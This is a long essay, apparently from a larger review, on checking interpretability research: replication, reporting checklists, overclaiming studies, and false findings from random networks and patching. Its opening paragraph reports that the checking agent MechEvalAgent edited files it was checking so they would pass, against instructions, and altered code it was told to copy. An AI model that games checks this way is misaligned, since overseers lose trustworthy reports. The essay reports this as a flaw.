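In early runs, MechEvalAgent sometimes edited the files it was checking so that they would pass, despite instructions not to. Bai and colleagues restricted its access to the files and monitored them for changes. It also tended to pass work when the checklist was ambiguous, and it sometimes altered code it was told to copy exactly. It agreed with the human assessors on whether code was redundant only 30% to 40% of the time.

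The human comparison has weaknesses too. The assessors also wrote the paper, and each project had only one assessor, so we don't know how often two people would have agreed. The assessors rated the program's judgements above 4.7 out of 5, but ratings from outsiders would be stronger evidence.

### Three studies of one task

Rerunning an experiment can also expose problems unrelated to faulty code. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) begin *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* with two peer-reviewed studies that explained the same behaviour differently. Both examined small networks, not language models. Given two rearrangements of five objects, the networks had learned to identify which of the 120 possible rearrangements has the same effect as doing those two in a row.

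In 2023 Chughtai and others proposed that the network turns each rearrangement into a matrix and multiplies the matrices. In 2024 Stander and others proposed that its neurons respond to sets of rearrangements, such as all those that move the second object to fourth place, and that the network narrows down the answer by ruling sets out.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) returned to the task in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*. They trained 100 networks and turned explanations into programs that prove a minimum accuracy for a network. Testing every pair of rearrangements gives the exact accuracy but takes 2.2 seconds per network. If an explanation is right, a program can use it to prove a minimum close to the true accuracy in less time.

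Neither earlier explanation produced a useful guarantee for any network. Wu and colleagues' explanation combined the two and added structure that both had missed. It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks, in about a third of the time. It guaranteed nothing for roughly half of the networks, and Wu and colleagues claim to understand only the rest. They also caution that a poor guarantee is weak evidence against an explanation, because the program may have set the guarantee too low.

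They then repeated Stander's interventions on a network to which Stander's explanation could not apply, and got broadly similar results. The original experiments had therefore given the explanation little support. Stander and others could have missed this however carefully they described their experiments.

Lan and colleagues call the two studies contradictory and blame inconsistent methods for the confusion. Wu and colleagues give a milder account. They report that the properties each study described were present in all the networks they examined, but that neither study had worked out how the neurons combine to produce the answer.

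### Continuous review

Resolving this took a third paper, but most corrections never become papers. Lan and colleagues mention a researcher who retested a well-known circuit in GPT-2 with a stricter method and recovered only a fraction of the original effect. That result is in a comment under a blog post. Other failed replications and small corrections are scattered across social media threads and chat servers, where newcomers are unlikely to find them.

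Lan and colleagues propose a public platform to run alongside peer review. Researchers would post replications, negative results, partial results and criticisms at any time, with the code attached, and could comment on a single plot instead of reviewing a whole paper. They would debate proposed guidelines on pages anyone could revise, citing experiments for and against each one. The platform would also record which claims depend on which assumptions. If someone showed that an assumption was false, the software would mark the claims that depend on it as doubtful and alert the people following them. For example, when Makelov and others raised their concern about patching, the platform could have warned the readers of every earlier paper that relied on patching.

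Researchers get little credit for checking other people's work, so the platform would give each user a public record of reviews, replications and corrections. Lan and colleagues hope employers will value these records as they value a programmer's published code. They also expect researchers to find standards restrictive, so they argue that the guidelines should be minimal and open to removal.

The proposal's weak point is participation. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that the platform has no users yet, and they cite discussions on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, as a sign that people will take part. But those discussions attract people because they concern results that are already famous, and the papers that most need checking may be ones that nobody is discussing.

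### Checklists at machine learning conferences

Conferences have mostly chosen the easier option of questioning the authors. At NeurIPS, authors answer "yes", "no" or "not applicable" to each question on a checklist and add a sentence or two of justification. The organisers reject any paper without the checklist and publish the answers with the accepted papers, according to the instructions printed in *FormCoach* (2025), an unrelated paper.

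*Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) lists the 15 checklist questions used in 2024. Authors must say whether their abstract matches the paper's contributions, whether they discuss limitations, and whether they report error bars. They must also say whether they state all their assumptions, but only for theoretical results. Researchers who claim to have found a circuit by patching could therefore answer "not applicable" to the question about assumptions without breaking any rule.

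*Reproducibility in NLP* (Magnusson, Smith and Dodge, 2023) provides the best evidence on the effect of such questions at these conferences. It covers 10,405 checklists from four NLP conferences in 2020 and 2021. Authors reported more about the computing they used, their hyperparameters and the spread of their results than authors in a hand-checked sample of earlier papers, although the improvement may have stalled after the first gains. The study had no control group, so other changes in the field could explain the rise, and the checklist figures are authors' own claims about their papers.

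Those claims are not always accurate. Papers with more "yes" answers were more likely to be accepted, but papers with "yes" for every item fell below the trend. Magnusson and colleagues suspect that some of these authors ticked every box without looking. They also cite figures from NeurIPS 2019, where authors claimed to provide code for 38.8% of submissions but reviewers could confirm it for only 27.7%. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020) reports that only 34% of reviewers at that conference found the checklist answers useful.

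Goldberg and colleagues tested whether a language model could help by comparing authors' checklist answers with their papers. Authors submitted 234 papers to the tool before the 2024 NeurIPS deadline. Only 78 people completed a survey afterwards, and over 70% of them found the tool useful, but the study could not show that it had caused any improvement. The tool read the paper but not any linked code, and Goldberg and colleagues found that invented justifications could make it more lenient. MechEvalAgent is harder to fool in this way because it checks whether the code runs, which does not depend on any justification.

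The conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) also reject papers that lack a section headed "Limitations". Magnusson's data end before that rule began, so they can't show whether it works. The rule can prompt a real admission. Lan and colleagues, for example, use this section of their ACL paper to report having no users. But authors can also comply by just writing that future work should test more models.

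### A randomised trial in animal research

Biologists have tested a reporting checklist in an experiment, described in *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance* (Hair, Macleod and colleagues, 2019). The checklist was based on the ARRIVE guidelines, which set out what a paper on live animals should report, such as how researchers assigned animals to groups and the animals' living conditions. In 2015 the journal *PLOS ONE* randomly divided 1,689 submitted manuscripts into two groups. It asked authors in one group to complete the checklist, giving the page on which they had reported each item, and handled the other group as usual. None of the authors, editors or reviewers knew about the trial.

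The journal accepted 672 of the manuscripts. Two trained assessors scored each one without knowing which group it belonged to, and a third settled their disagreements.

| What the paper reported | No checklist | Checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Everything in the guidelines | 0% | 0% |
| Typical (median) share of relevant items | 36.8% | 39.5% |
| Housing and care conditions, such as food and lighting | 52.1% | 74.1% |
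| Whether animals were assigned at random | 29.1% | 41.5% |
| Whether assessors knew each animal's treatment | 18.8% | 19.2% |
| How the researchers chose the sample size | 3.5% | 7.6% |

Of the 38 items in the guidelines, only the reporting of housing and care conditions improved by a statistically significant amount. The rise for random assignment looks promising, but Hair and colleagues found it in an exploratory analysis and did not test it for significance. They had designed the trial to detect large changes, such as a rise from 30% to 50%, so it could have missed modest ones. The checklist also kept manuscripts in the editorial office about three days longer.

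In the trial, the journal never compared the completed checklists with the manuscripts, and 31 of the 332 accepted papers in the checklist group had no completed checklist. Hair and colleagues suspect that a checklist works only if editors check it. They point to ten *Nature* journals that required a different checklist when authors first revised their papers. Reporting improved more at those journals than at comparable ones, though that comparison was not randomized.

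*Reporting of 3Rs Approaches in Preclinical Animal Experimental Studies*, a later survey of 250 animal studies from 2018, supports that suspicion. Eighteen claimed to follow the ARRIVE guidelines, but none came close to doing so. Three included a completed checklist, and the answers did not always match the paper.

### Registered reports

Another reform is the registered report, in which a journal reviews the question and methods before researchers collect data, then commits to publishing the results whatever they are. In 2021 Scheel and others compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 randomly chosen ordinary papers. The results supported the paper's first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

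That gap is far larger than anything in the ARRIVE trial, but the authors chose which format to use. Many registered reports were replications, and researchers may prefer the format for hypotheses they already doubt, so some of the gap probably comes from differences in the hypotheses tested.

Registration would suit some claims about language models. The addition study could register the prediction that patching 30 + 47 into 17 + 25 will give 32. Psychologists must recruit new participants to test a prediction, but this experiment takes minutes, so researchers could run it privately and register the prediction only if it worked. A reviewer could make this harder by choosing the sums after registration.

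### What reviewers reward

Authors may also fear that reviewers will mark them down for admitting that they don't know why something happens. Nakkiran and Belkin (2022) argue in *Incentivizing Empirical Science in Machine Learning* that the big conferences did not properly accommodate experimental work that neither proves a theorem nor improves an application. At the time, none of the three largest had a subject area for such work or guidelines for reviewing it. Reviewers asked for better performance, or for theoretical justification of findings that were valuable without it.

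An obvious way for an author to satisfy the second request is to add a plausible explanation that nobody has tested. Nakkiran and Belkin propose creating a subject area and a prize for experimental science, and telling reviewers to judge only the claims a paper makes. Under their guidelines, a reviewer could not fault a surprising experiment for lacking an explanation.

They describe the problem as "folklore" among researchers and support the claim with a list of observations, not data on reviewers' scores. NeurIPS tells its reviewers not to penalise honesty about limitations, but finding out whether they comply would take an experiment.

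There is better evidence that conferences fail to reward authors for sharing code. In Magnusson's data, reviewers rated papers with a link to code 0.30 points higher for reproducibility on a five-point scale, but the conferences accepted papers with and without a link at nearly the same rate.

### Which errors each approach catches

| Problem in the addition study | Would disclosure reveal it? | Would rerunning the work reveal it? |
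|---|---|---|
| The code disables layer 13 instead of layer 12 | No, because the authors don't know | Yes |
| The script marks only the first 20 sums | Only if the authors remember doing it | Yes |
| The authors tried ten layers and reported the best | Yes, if they are honest | Only if they kept their records |
| The errors fit both carrying and memorisation | Yes, if they have thought of both | No, the same results would come back |
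| The finding fails on another model | They can say they haven't tested it | Yes, if the checker tries another model |

Neither approach makes the other unnecessary. A checker who reruns the ablation and gets 31% again has confirmed the measurement but learned nothing about whether the model carries. Someone who reran only the attribution graphs that Lindsey and colleagues published would have seen repeated successes without learning how often the method fails.

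Disclosure takes far less work than a full check. Bai's human assessors needed an average of 3.35 hours for each human-written project. At that rate, checking every NeurIPS submission from 2025 would take about 72,000 hours, or a year's work for 36 people. MechEvalAgent took around an hour per project. Interpretability experiments are unusually easy to repeat because the model already exists. Checking a claim about how training shapes a model could require training it again, which few outsiders could afford. A sensible conference would ask every author for disclosure and save full checks for papers it is about to accept or that other researchers plan to build on.

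### When the model is closed

Research is hardest for outsiders to check when a company keeps its model's weights private. Outsiders can send prompts to Claude 3.5 Haiku, but they can't read its activations or disable its parts, so they can't rerun Anthropic's experiments on how it adds numbers. If the company changes or withdraws a model, outsiders can't repeat the behavioural tests either.

Readers of these papers depend much more on disclosure. Authors can still publish their prompts, the model's raw outputs and their scoring scripts, which would let others catch scoring errors. They can also apply the same method to an open model. Success there would show that the method can work, but would not confirm their findings about the closed model. The only complete check is for an outside team to run the experiments on the company's own computers, with freedom to publish whatever it finds. Without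 that, readers have to trust the authors' claim about a closed model's mechanism, and the authors should state in the abstract that no outsider has been able to test it.

### A trial that would compare them

A conference could settle much of this by randomly dividing its interpretability submissions into four groups. The first would go through ordinary review. In the second, authors would have to state their assumptions and unknowns, and an editor would send back any statement that would fit another paper unchanged. In the third, an outside checker would run the code and report to the authors and reviewers. The fourth would get both the required statements and the code check.

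After the final decisions, assessors who did not know which group each paper was in would compare its main claims with its evidence and try to reproduce its central result. They should not use the same program as the checker, or they would miss the same errors. They should also assess rejected papers, which the ARRIVE trial left out, because either measure might work by getting bad papers rejected. Papers on closed models would need separate analysis, since the checker could run only part of the work.

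The trial wouldn't have to be very large. Suppose that 40% of papers normally make at least one claim that their evidence doesn't support, and that a useful measure would cut this to 25%. By the usual formula, the trial would need about 150 papers with the measure and 150 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Each paper counts towards both comparisons, so about 300 papers would be enough to test both disclosure and outside checking, provided that neither changes how well the other works. The 40% is a guess, and the organisers would need a better estimate before choosing the number of papers.

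## How often papers claim more than they show

A pilot study by Joshi and colleagues comes closest to a measurement that could replace the guessed 40%. They collected 186 claims from 50 papers on the internals of models, published between 2021 and 2026. By their rules, about half the claims implied more than the methods behind them could establish.

### How the pilot study scored a claim

Each claim received two scores on the scale of causal levels, where 1 is association, 2 is intervention and 3 is counterfactual. The first score depended on the method. A probe scored 1, patching or ablation scored 2, and a test of whether a component is necessary scored 3. The second score depended on the wording. "Predicts" scored 1, "mediates" scored 2, and "encodes", "performs" and "the circuit" scored 3. The gap was then

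gap = max(0, wording level − method level)

so a paper that claimed less than it had shown scored 0. Joshi and colleagues left out one claim because it had no method to score.

| Gap | Claims | Share | Typical case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86 | 46.5% | "Ablating these heads degrades performance", after an ablation |
| 1 | 76 | 41.1% | "The circuit", after activation patching |
| 2 | 23 | 12.4% | "Encodes", after a probe |

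Of the 185 claims, 99 (53.5%) had a gap. The 95% interval runs from about 44% to 63%. It is wide partly because claims from the same paper tend to be similar, so the calculation treats the 50 papers as the units. For 12 of the 99 claims, the gap came only from the word "the" or a conventional verb. Counting those 12 as having no gap lowers the rate to 47.0%.

The average rate was highest in the 16 papers on circuits, at 64%. It was 50% in three papers on where models store facts, 45% in five papers on evaluation, 35% in seven applied papers, and 47% in the other 19. Most of these groups are too small to compare reliably. Joshi and colleagues suggest that applied papers do better because their authors describe how well a system works and rarely need words like "encodes".

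Gaps appeared in 72 of 135 claims from abstracts (53.3%) and 27 of 51 from the rest of the text (52.9%). Joshi and colleagues infer that strong wording is a habit of the field, not a result of squeezing findings into a short abstract. That inference is shaky. When they had 43 of the claims checked against the original papers, about one in six needed correcting, usually because the location was wrong, such as a claim from the abstract marked as one from the main text. With only 51 claims from outside abstracts, the study could also have missed a difference of ten percentage points.

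Some evidence from other fields suggests that the strength of a paper's claims varies by section. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) used a language model to rate how strongly papers in eight journals stated their main result. The discussion sections were the least confident part in six of the journals.

### Language models as coders

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 did the main scoring, using a codebook and five worked examples. People defined the levels, reviewed the reasoning in the examples and oversaw the work. Seven language models, including Opus 4.5, then independently scored every claim with the same codebook.

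Joshi and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. They had decided in advance that alpha should exceed 0.6, and it was 0.66 for the method but only 0.56 for the wording. The share of claims with a gap averaged 51% across the seven models, ranging from 34% with DeepSeek V3 to 66% with Mistral Large.

Both extremes fall outside the published interval of 44% to 63%, which covers only the uncertainty from sampling papers. The same model, Opus 4.5, found gaps in 53.5% of claims in the original session, where it could look up papers and had human oversight, but in 41.9% when it worked from a fixed prompt. Closer agreement would not have shown that the estimates were right, because models trained on the same interpretability papers may share the same biases.

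### The words behind the rate

For method, 36 claims scored at the observational level, 150 at the interventional level, and none at the counterfactual level (level 3). Any claim that used a level 3 word therefore had a gap, so the result depends heavily on which words Joshi and colleagues put on the level 3 list.

They acknowledge that researchers often use "encodes" loosely to mean "is decodable from", and that "the circuit" may just mean the circuit the researchers found. Their checklist for authors scores "encodes" as a claim of association. Scoring it that way here would lower the overall rate to 41% if all 23 gaps of two levels came from probes described with that word.

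They ignored hedges such as "may encode", but this probably made little difference, because the notes recorded an explicit hedge for only three of the 99 claims with a gap. Qualifications elsewhere in a paper may matter more. An author who wrote "the circuit" in the abstract and "other circuits may exist" in the discussion got the same score as one who never mentioned other circuits.

Joshi and colleagues warn readers not to cite the rate as evidence that interpretability findings are untrustworthy. For example, one paper they worked through described "fully reverse-engineering" an algorithm, a claim the codebook scored as one or two levels too high, yet several other groups had replicated the findings. The pilot was meant to measure the risk that someone skimming a paper takes away too much, but it did not test whether readers actually do.

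### Lin and Liu's two audits

Lin and Liu instead checked whether authors state the identification assumptions that their disclosure rule would require. In their first audit, one person coded ten papers, chosen by hand to cover four kinds of method. In the second, two people independently coded 30 papers.

| Question | Ten papers, one coder | Agreement between two coders on 30 papers |
|---|---|---|
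| What does the abstract claim? | 2 explicitly causal without a stated basis, 8 implicitly causal | 80% (κ = 0.56) |
| Does the paper state its assumptions? | 0 in a dedicated section, 6 partly, 4 not at all | 57% (κ = 0.26) |
| Does it include a test that could refute the claim? | 0 yes, 3 partly, 7 no | 77% (κ = 0.52) |
| Does a validation metric stand in for the assumptions? | 5 yes, 3 partly, 2 no | 77% (κ = 0.43) |

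The statistic κ (Cohen's kappa) adjusts agreement for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The coders gave the same answer to the question about assumptions for 17 of the 30 papers (57%). They would have agreed on about 42% by chance, so κ is (0.57 − 0.42)/(1 − 0.42), or 0.26.

The first audit included a search of each paper's main text, so its finding that none of the ten had a section on identification assumptions is informative about those papers, but Lin and Liu do not offer it as an estimate for the whole field. Even a random sample of ten could mislead. If a quarter of all papers had such a section, about 6% of random samples of ten would include no paper with one.

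In the second audit, neither coder found a dedicated section in any of the 30 papers. The number of papers that used a validation metric in place of assumptions was 19 with disagreements settled in the authors' favour and 26 with them settled the other way. The stricter count included all six papers on sparse autoencoders but only two of the seven on activation patching. Lin and Liu think researchers who use patching have become more careful because others have published examples of misleading patching results.

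The two coders in the second audit had only each paper's title, abstract, venue, year and type of method. Abstracts have no sections, so the coders could not have found a section on assumptions even if a paper contained one. They also could not tell whether authors who reported a validation metric in the abstract stated their assumptions in the main text. The audit therefore shows only what the abstracts leave out.

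Lin and Liu explain this limit in the body of their paper, but in their abstract they write that "dedicated identification sections are absent" from the 30 papers. This is a claim about the main texts of those papers, based on their abstracts.

*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), a much larger audit, examined papers that evaluate language models in fields such as medicine, law and education. Some of these models can work through a problem at length before answering, and users can switch this reasoning on or off. Among papers about such models, 2.2% of abstracts disclosed which setting the researchers had used, compared with 21.2% of full texts, so a count based on abstracts alone would have missed most of the disclosures.

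Lin and Liu argue that the coders' poor agreement about assumptions further supports their rule, because clear statements would have been easy to recognise. That may be true, but coders who had not read the papers would probably have disagreed anyway. When another person coded the same 30 records, agreement with the earlier verdicts was even lower, with a κ of 0.08 on assumptions and 0.25 on validation metrics.

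### A survey of 617 explainability papers

*Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) covered far more papers by asking simpler questions. Explainability research includes mechanistic interpretability and other work, such as methods that highlight the parts of an image that influenced a classifier.

The researchers searched abstracts from six meetings of the ICML, NeurIPS and ICLR conferences for words such as "explainable" and "interpretability". They then used a language model to discard papers that were not mainly about explaining models, which left 617. They had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answer 20 yes-or-no questions about what each remaining paper claimed to do.

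| Does the paper claim to... | Yes |
|---|---|
| propose a new method as its main contribution? | 77% |
| demonstrate a concrete use, such as finding errors in a model? | 76% |
| test whether its explanations are faithful? | 56% |
| be mainly about mechanistic interpretability? | 19% |
| define interpretability or explainability mathematically? | 11% |
| include a user study? | 11% |

Moshkovitz and colleagues conclude that researchers are producing methods faster than they are working out what an explanation is and how to test one. They used Gemini to record the papers' claims but not to judge them, so a paper that tested faithfulness badly still counts towards the 56%. The other 44% were not necessarily overclaiming, because about half of all the papers claimed to be mainly about models designed to be interpretable, and Moshkovitz and colleagues regard faithfulness as built into such models.

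To check Gemini's accuracy, they answered 25 of its 12,340 questions themselves and agreed with it on 22 (88%). Suppose 12% of its answers to every question were wrong, equally often in both directions. If the true rate is p, the survey would record

recorded rate = 0.88p + 0.12(1 − p)

A recorded 77% would then mean a true rate of about 86%, and a recorded 56% would mean about 58%. But even if no paper had included a user study, errors alone would produce a recorded rate of 12%, slightly above the survey's 11%. Gemini probably makes fewer mistakes on such an easy question, but 25 checks spread over 20 questions are too few to confirm it. The survey is good evidence that most explainability papers propose new methods, but its low percentages are much less certain.

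### One sentence under two sets of rules

Suppose the invented addition study had used activation patching and its abstract had included the sentence "We identify the circuit that performs carrying, which reproduces 80% of the model's behaviour." The table applies both coding schemes to this sentence and to three changed versions of the paper. The last two columns answer Lin and Liu's question of whether a validation metric substitutes for the assumptions.

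| Version of the paper | Gap in the pilot's scheme | Metric replaces assumptions (full text) | Metric replaces assumptions (abstract only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original sentence, with no assumptions stated | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| "We identify what may be the circuit that performs carrying...", with no assumptions stated | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| The original sentence, with a section in the main text on what the 80% does and does not establish | 1 | No | Yes |
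| "Patching these components changes answers to sums with carries, and they reproduce 80% of the model's behaviour", with no assumptions stated | 0 | Yes | Yes |

Under the pilot's scheme, the paper scores better if the authors change the verb, even if they state no assumptions. Under Lin and Liu's scheme, it scores better if they add the section and the coder reads that far. If Joshi and colleagues had used their more lenient rule for conventional wording, the first three versions would probably have scored 0 as well. So a critic could report that this paper overclaims, and a defender could report that it doesn't, without either misreading it.

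### What a prevalence study would need

These studies show that strong causal wording is common in the interpretability papers examined, and that none of ten selected papers had a section on identification assumptions. They do not show what proportion of papers make a claim that their evidence does not support. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the models tested. This is close to the pilot's 53.5%, but the two figures measure different things, so neither confirms the other.

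To estimate the rate reliably, researchers would have to draw papers at random from a complete list, such as every paper a few conferences accepted in one year. They should include papers that treat a model's written reasoning as an explanation, which none of the three groups asked about. The pilot's 50 papers gave a margin of error of about 9.5 percentage points either way, so about 180 papers with a similar number of claims each would reduce it to 5.

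Coders would need the full text, because a claim's support and qualifications may be many pages away from it. *RIGOURATE* (James, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) shows that software can help. It used eight language models to extract 10,641 claims from the abstracts and introductions of 872 machine learning papers, find the relevant evidence in the rest of each paper, and score each claim from 0 (well supported) to 1 (clearly overstated). When two human evaluators rated 30 of the claims, the alpha for agreement with the automated scores was 0.62. But the sample included only papers whose reviewers had all given the same overall score, so it cannot show how often papers across the field overstate their claims.

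A language model could find the passages, and at least two people could then judge each claim independently. They should first practise on papers outside the sample and revise the codebook until they agree well. Otherwise the rate could change by 30 percentage points depending on who codes the papers, as it did in the pilot.

The study would also have to test what readers infer, because the codebooks are based only on assumptions about it. Researchers could describe one probe result to two randomly chosen groups, telling one that layer 12 "encodes" whether a sum needs a carry and the other that this "can be decoded from" layer 12. Both groups would then predict whether erasing the information from layer 12 would change the model's answers. The probe result doesn't show whether it would, so if the first group were more likely to expect a change, "encodes" would be misleading them. If the groups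 gave the same predictions, the codebook should treat the two phrases alike. The researchers should test specialists and outsiders separately, because a convention that misleads nobody in the field could still mislead an official who cites the paper.

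## Why several explanations can fit the same evidence

A cautiously worded claim can still be wrong, because some methods produce findings even when there is nothing to find. In 2009 Bennett and others put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. Using a standard analysis, they found places in the salmon's brain where the signal was significantly related to the emotional situations.

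*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on the insides of models has a similar weakness. Several methods in this field give plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

### A thousand tests at the 5% level

The salmon result came from running a great many tests without allowing for their number. Researchers usually call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time. Suppose a team tests 1,000 features of a model for a link with carrying, and none of them has one. The expected number of significant results is still

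1,000 × 0.05 = 50

If the tests are independent, the number will usually fall between about 36 and 64. A paper that showed only the ten strongest results would look convincing.

Most of the significant results can still be false even when some are real. Suppose the team also tests 20 features that do track carrying, and detects 16 of them. It then has 66 significant results, and 50 of them (76%) are false. A common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 1,000 tests, the threshold becomes 0.00005 and the expected number of false findings drops from 50 to 0.05, but the team will miss some of the weaker real links.

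*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* deliberately repeats the mistake of testing many correlations without correcting for multiple comparisons. It gives 300 sentences from film reviews to a version of the language model BERT with random weights, then correlates the model's activations with whether each review was positive. Some correlations pass the 5% threshold, though according to the paper, a correction should remove them.

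### What a random network already contains

Other false findings survive any correction, because a random network still preserves a lot of information about its input. In the invented addition study, for example, suppose a program gives each of the 90 two-digit numbers a list of 1,000 random values and represents a sum by adding the lists for its two numbers. Researchers then train a probe to predict whether the sum needs a carry.

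The probe gives each position in the list a weight. Because there are more positions than numbers, some set of weights gives every number a score equal to its last digit. The probe then scores 17 + 25 as 7 + 5 = 12, and 30 + 47 as 0 + 7 = 7. If it answers "carry" whenever the total is above 9.5, it is always right. The probe, not the random lists, computes the carry, and it learned to do so from the labelled examples.

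Researchers can detect this by running the same probe on copies of the model with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison into a test:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks)

If 20 of 100 random networks match the trained one, p is 21/101, or about 0.21, and the finding is not significant.

The paper tries this on three published kinds of probe, with 100 random networks for each. Probes that predicted whether film reviews were positive did much better than guessing at every layer of the trained BERT, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random networks. For probes that predicted parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable. The third kind of probe predicted the latitude and longitude of named places from the activations of a small model, Pythia-160M. Here the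 random networks kept the trained model's initial list of numbers for each word, and these lists alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. Random layers reduced that to about 38%. The trained layers slightly improved it, and by the final layers the trained model was clearly ahead.

If a probe is equally accurate on trained and random networks, its accuracy is no evidence that training put the probed information in the layers, though the trained layers may still contain it.

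### Sparse autoencoders on networks that learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran the same kind of check on sparse autoencoders. They compared each trained Pythia model, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with several randomised versions. They also included a control that gave every word new random numbers each time it appeared, so the model could not detect repeated words.

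The test used 100 sampled features from each autoencoder. For each feature, a larger language model read passages that activated it and wrote a description. The model then saw passages with some words marked and judged, from the description alone, whether those words activated the feature. Many researchers treat a high score on this test as a sign that the autoencoder has found meaningful features.

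In the largest model, scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. In the smallest models, the randomised versions did worse than the trained one, so the trained and randomised versions became harder to tell apart by score as model size increased.

In randomised models, most features responded to one word or a handful of words at every depth, whereas in trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. A feature that responds only to "Tuesday" is very easy to describe, so it scores well even though the network has done nothing with the word. Heap and colleagues say that autoencoders may still find learned features in trained models, but that a high average score cannot show this.

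### Two procedures for exclusive-or

Outperforming a random network shows that training made a difference, but not which mechanism it produced. One of the simplest examples is exclusive-or, which outputs 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. One way to compute it is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is.

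| Inputs | "At least one" | "Both" | "Only the first" | "Only the second" | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two procedures give the same output for all four inputs, so behavioural tests cannot distinguish them, but activation patching can. Suppose a network has two internal parts, and researchers want to know whether the parts compute "at least one" and "both", or "only the first" and "only the second". The researchers run the network on 1, 1, where it outputs 0, and replace one part's value with its value from a run on 0, 0. They then repeat the test with the other part.

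If the parts compute "at least one" and "both", replacing the value of "both" changes it from 1 to 0. The value of "at least one" is still 1, so the network outputs 1. If the parts compute "only the first" and "only the second", each value is 0 in both runs, so replacing either one leaves the output at 0.

### 45,543 explanations of one small network

This test is decisive because the network has only two parts and the researchers know where to look. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a slightly larger network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute exclusive-or perfectly. The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit, running each one alone with the rest of the network removed.

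They found 85 circuits that reproduced the behaviour perfectly. For each circuit, they then looked for ways to read its neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that fit the recorded activations. They found an average of about 536 readings per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

They also started from two procedures for exclusive-or and searched for neurons that responded to interventions exactly as each procedure's steps should. They found 159 matches, with some for each procedure. Researchers have to choose which of the six neurons, and which ranges of their activations, stand for each step, and each procedure passed every test under some of those choices.

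The figure of 45,543 overstates the disagreement, because Méloux and colleagues count two circuits as different even if they differ by a single connection, and count the same procedure in two sets of neurons as two explanations. The smaller result is more worrying, because patching was supposed to separate rival procedures and here both passed.

The problem was worse in bigger networks. When the researchers enlarged each hidden layer from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. Less than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match between a procedure and a set of neurons, and none had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network on several logic tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four tasks, perhaps because fewer neurons were available for each task. Language models learn a huge number of tasks, so the problem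 may be less severe in them. The researchers accept that their networks are very different from language models, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales has to show why.

### Choosing the simplest circuit

Scientists often choose the simplest of several theories that fit the evidence. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example where this fails. A model copies its input, X, to two internal parts, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. A circuit with only A, only B, or both reproduces the behaviour perfectly. Preferring smaller circuits rules out the correct one, which has both parts, and leaves the other two tied.

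Researchers can rule out the wrong circuits with extra interventions. If they set A to 1 when X is 0, the model outputs 1, but the circuit with only B predicts 0, so they can reject that circuit. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit with only A in the same way. When one candidate is exactly right, as it is here, each new intervention either shortens the list of remaining candidates or leaves it unchanged. In a large model, however, nobody knows in advance which interventions will shorten the list.

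Having several explanations can be acceptable, but only if they agree about whatever the reader plans to do. Méloux and colleagues point out that someone could ask only for an explanation that predicts and controls the model, in which case having several is no problem. Physicists, for example, get identical predictions from two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world in different terms. But a developer who wants to disable the part of a network that detects "both" needs to know whether the network has such a part.

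### Patching a dormant pathway

Activation patching can also succeed for the wrong reason. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that a patch can make a model behave as if some feature had changed, even though it works through a normally dormant pathway. They studied methods that patch a direction, meaning a particular combination of neurons, instead of whole neurons.

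An invented network with three neurons shows how this is possible. The network simply outputs the number it receives.

| | What it does | Effect on output | Input 1 | Input 5 | Input 1, patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | Copies the input | None | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Neuron 2 | Stays at 0 | Counts double | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Neuron 3 | Copies the input | Counts once | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Output | | | 1 | 5 | 5 |

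Without patching, only neuron 3 affects the output. Now suppose researchers patch the direction that combines neurons 1 and 2 equally, using the run on 5. The two neurons total 1 in the original run and 5 in the other, so the patch adds 2 to each. The output becomes 1 + 2 × 2 = 5, which is what the researchers would expect if they had found where the network stores its input. Yet neuron 1 has no effect on the output, and neuron 2 has none until it is patched. If the researchers had patched the two neurons separately, neither patch would have changed the output, and they would have known that something was wrong.

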